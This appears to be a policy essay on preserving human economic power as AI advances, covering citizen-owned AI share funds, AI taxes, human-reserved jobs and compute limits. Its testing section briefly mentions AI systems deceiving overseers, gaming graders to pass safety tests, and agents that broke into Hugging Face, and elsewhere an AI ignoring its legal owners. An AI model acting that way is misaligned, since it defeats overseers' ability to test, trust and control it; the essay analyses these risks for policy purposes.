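Shared ownership might protect people better than a payment, because company shares usually carry votes. The US government has begun to open investment accounts for children. Anthropic proposes extending them to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults, and funding them partly with shares in AI companies. Such accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years, and even at 15 per cent it becomes only $12,400. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not make up for job losses that happen soon.

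The proposal would give people a financial stake but does not mention votes. Ordinary voting shares would not help much, because wealthier people can buy more shares and so get more votes, and some technology founders hold special shares with extra votes. People can also sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, but many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry.

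A public fund could avoid this by holding the shares permanently and letting citizens elect its board, with one vote each. It would need a large stake to influence companies' decisions. Norway's oil fund voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2025, but other shareholders approved it. A citizens' fund with 30 or 40 per cent of the votes in every large AI company would be hard to ignore.

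Such a fund would do more than a basic income to preserve people's influence, because they could use its votes to change what companies do. It would still depend on courts to enforce those votes and on board members who understood companies run largely by AI. Citizens would therefore need to set it up while they still had other kinds of bargaining power. The fund would not stop an AI system that ignored its legal owners.

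People could also own compute directly. Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of an AI system's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. A fixed amount of compute would become a smaller part of the total as companies built more data centres, while a fixed percentage would grow with the total. In either case, whoever ran the data centre could cut people off unless a court or government prevented it.

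### Taxing capital and AI

Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, distinguishes taxing AI to raise revenue from taxing it to discourage harm. Governments may need new revenue because most tax wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of capital income. If labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, tax revenue drops from 24 to about 22 per cent of national income, while more people need support.

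Taxes can also steer companies towards technology that works with people instead of replacing them. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz conclude that some steering is worthwhile because compensating displaced workers through taxes and benefits has costs of its own. Without those costs, governments could let companies automate freely and share out the gains. Steering becomes less useful as labour's role in the economy shrinks, because there are fewer wages left to protect.

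The electricity tax in the survey would be far too small for either purpose. The median economist expects AI to use 4 per cent of American electricity in 2030. Taxing all of that at $50 per megawatt-hour would raise about $8 billion, or roughly $30 per adult. The tax also wouldn't discourage much automation. One of Nvidia's GB200 units, which cost around $60,000 in 2024, draws about 2.7 kilowatts, so running it all year would add about $1,200 in tax.

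A tax on AI large enough to pay for a basic income would give the government a reason to resist limits on AI, because every new data centre would bring in revenue. Oil states resist limits on drilling for much the same reason. Funding public services from several sources, including taxes on land and consumption, would reduce this conflict of interest.

### Keeping some roles for people

The law already reserves some positions for humans. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists politicians, judges and company officers, and notes that many medical and legal services also require a human professional. Korinek expects these rules to weaken if AI does the work better or more cheaply. Some professionals may become a "human veneer", merely passing on what AI has decided.

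jesswhittles suggests choosing which jobs to protect according to how much power they give humanity, not how many people would otherwise be unemployed. Soldiers and police officers are obvious candidates, because a government that needs them cannot easily give orders that most of them would refuse. The United States has roughly two million of them, a little over 1 per cent of its workforce, so keeping these roles human would cost the economy little. It might cost more in war, if an enemy's automated forces reacted faster. That makes an international agreement important.

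Requiring a human in the role is not enough if that person has no time to think. A judge who approves 200 AI-written rulings in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A useful law would also limit caseloads and require judges to decide some cases without AI, so that they keep the ability to disagree with it.

Slowing automation across the whole economy would protect more people's bargaining power, but it would cost much more. If it cut growth from 5 to 3 per cent a year for a decade, the economy would be about 17 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That could mean less money for hospitals and pensions as well as for the owners of machines.

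Anthropic would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 per cent and the economy could not adapt. It wants the rules to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. It also suggests tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI, but warns that the credits could keep unproductive firms in business.

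Anthropic adds that some measures to preserve jobs could do harm if demand for human work never recovered, because they would tie income more closely to employment when society might need to loosen that tie. But employment also gives people bargaining power. A government that expected work to disappear could create other sources of income and influence before it stopped protecting jobs.

### Measuring what AI does

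Anthropic's framework uses unemployment as its main trigger, with stronger measures at about 10 per cent and again above historical peaks. That trigger makes sense for income support, but unemployment could stay at 5 per cent while AI took over decisions or research. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, participation and the labour share, and wants AI companies to report how customers use their systems, but none of these would directly show who is in control.

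Korinek and Patrick McKelvey propose separate accounts for an "AI economy", which includes everything AI produces. Everything else, including the energy and chips that AI buys, counts as part of the human economy. Besides showing AI's share of output, these accounts could suggest that the AI economy depended less on people, if it kept growing while its purchases from the human economy fell. But the figures would be hard to interpret, because machines might also be making the chips and generating the power.

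An auditor could test how much a ministry depends on AI to decide benefit claims by sampling its decisions and recording how often officials overruled the AI. The auditor could then ask the officials to run the office without the AI for a week. If they could not, the ministry would have lost the ability to take the work back, even if an official still signed every letter.

### Testing and limiting the strongest systems

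Developers can test an AI system before release for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for behaviour such as deceiving its overseers. If it fails, they can fix it, restrict who uses it or keep it off the market. This policy addresses the risk of a takeover most directly, but a system that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards may pass without being safe. Testing before release also comes too late for systems that cause harm while still inside the company, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

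A government could go further and limit how much compute developers may use to train a system. The limit would need regular updates because algorithms keep improving. Korinek cites an estimate that they make each unit of compute about 2.5 times as effective every year, so after three years a developer could get almost 16 times as much out of the same amount. A limit on one type of training might also just move the work elsewhere, as mostly happened when OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026.

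Countries may do too little of either because safety is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Suppose stricter rules would cost one country £10 billion and prevent £30 billion of expected harm worldwide, including £6 billion of harm to that country. It would lose £4 billion by acting alone, although the world would gain £20 billion. Korinek therefore thinks AI safety will need international cooperation and funding.

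Limits on the most capable AI systems would also give people more time to deal with gradual disempowerment, but they would do less for workers whom existing systems can replace.

### Should AI safety put jobs first?

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers focus too narrowly on misuse and existential risk. They think the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". As evidence that the harm has begun, they cite research on freelance work that found 21 per cent fewer advertisements for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and 17 per cent fewer for image creation after AI image generators arrived.

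Recommended policies include better unemployment insurance and retraining, a larger role for workers in making AI policy, and open publication of AI models and training data. Another recommendation is that AI companies label what their systems generate and pay the writers and artists whose work they use. One method of setting royalties comes from game theory. Suppose an AI system would earn £60 using only Ann's books, £40 using only Ben's, and £120 using both. Ann's books add £60 if they are included first and £80 if they are included second, so she gets the average, £70. Ben gets £50 by the same method.

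The researchers considered slowing AI down but doubted it would work, because development might move to other countries. They also respond to two objections to their priorities. Some economists expect markets to create new jobs, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but the researchers reply that AI can automate complex thinking across many industries at once. Another objection is that safety research should cover only catastrophes. They answer that job losses and inequality could build up until society becomes unstable, and that people are poor at judging distant catastrophic risks.

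These are good reasons to study work as part of AI safety, but not to put it first. The most immediate harm is not always the worst, and governments can compensate displaced workers later, but they cannot reverse a successful AI takeover. Labour ministries, unions and thousands of economists already work on employment, while far fewer people know how to test whether an AI system is deceiving its makers. If distant risks are hard to judge, underestimating them is as much a concern as overestimating them.

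The recommendation on open models also involves a conflict between risks. If anyone can download and run a powerful system, control over the economy is less concentrated in a few companies, which could help prevent gradual disempowerment. But nobody can recall the copies if the system turns out to be dangerous, so limits on its use would be almost impossible to enforce. Hazra and colleagues do not discuss how to weigh these effects.

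jesswhittles proposes a narrower priority, which is to find out how to stop job displacement from leading to total human disempowerment. Many people who worry about extreme risks may regard jobs as somebody else's subject, and most of those who study jobs are not thinking about humanity's loss of control. jesswhittles also suggests alliances between people who worry that certain groups, such as disabled people, are losing power in society and people who worry about humanity as a whole losing it to machines. Both probably face the same question, which is what kind of power a good life requires and how to separate it from work.
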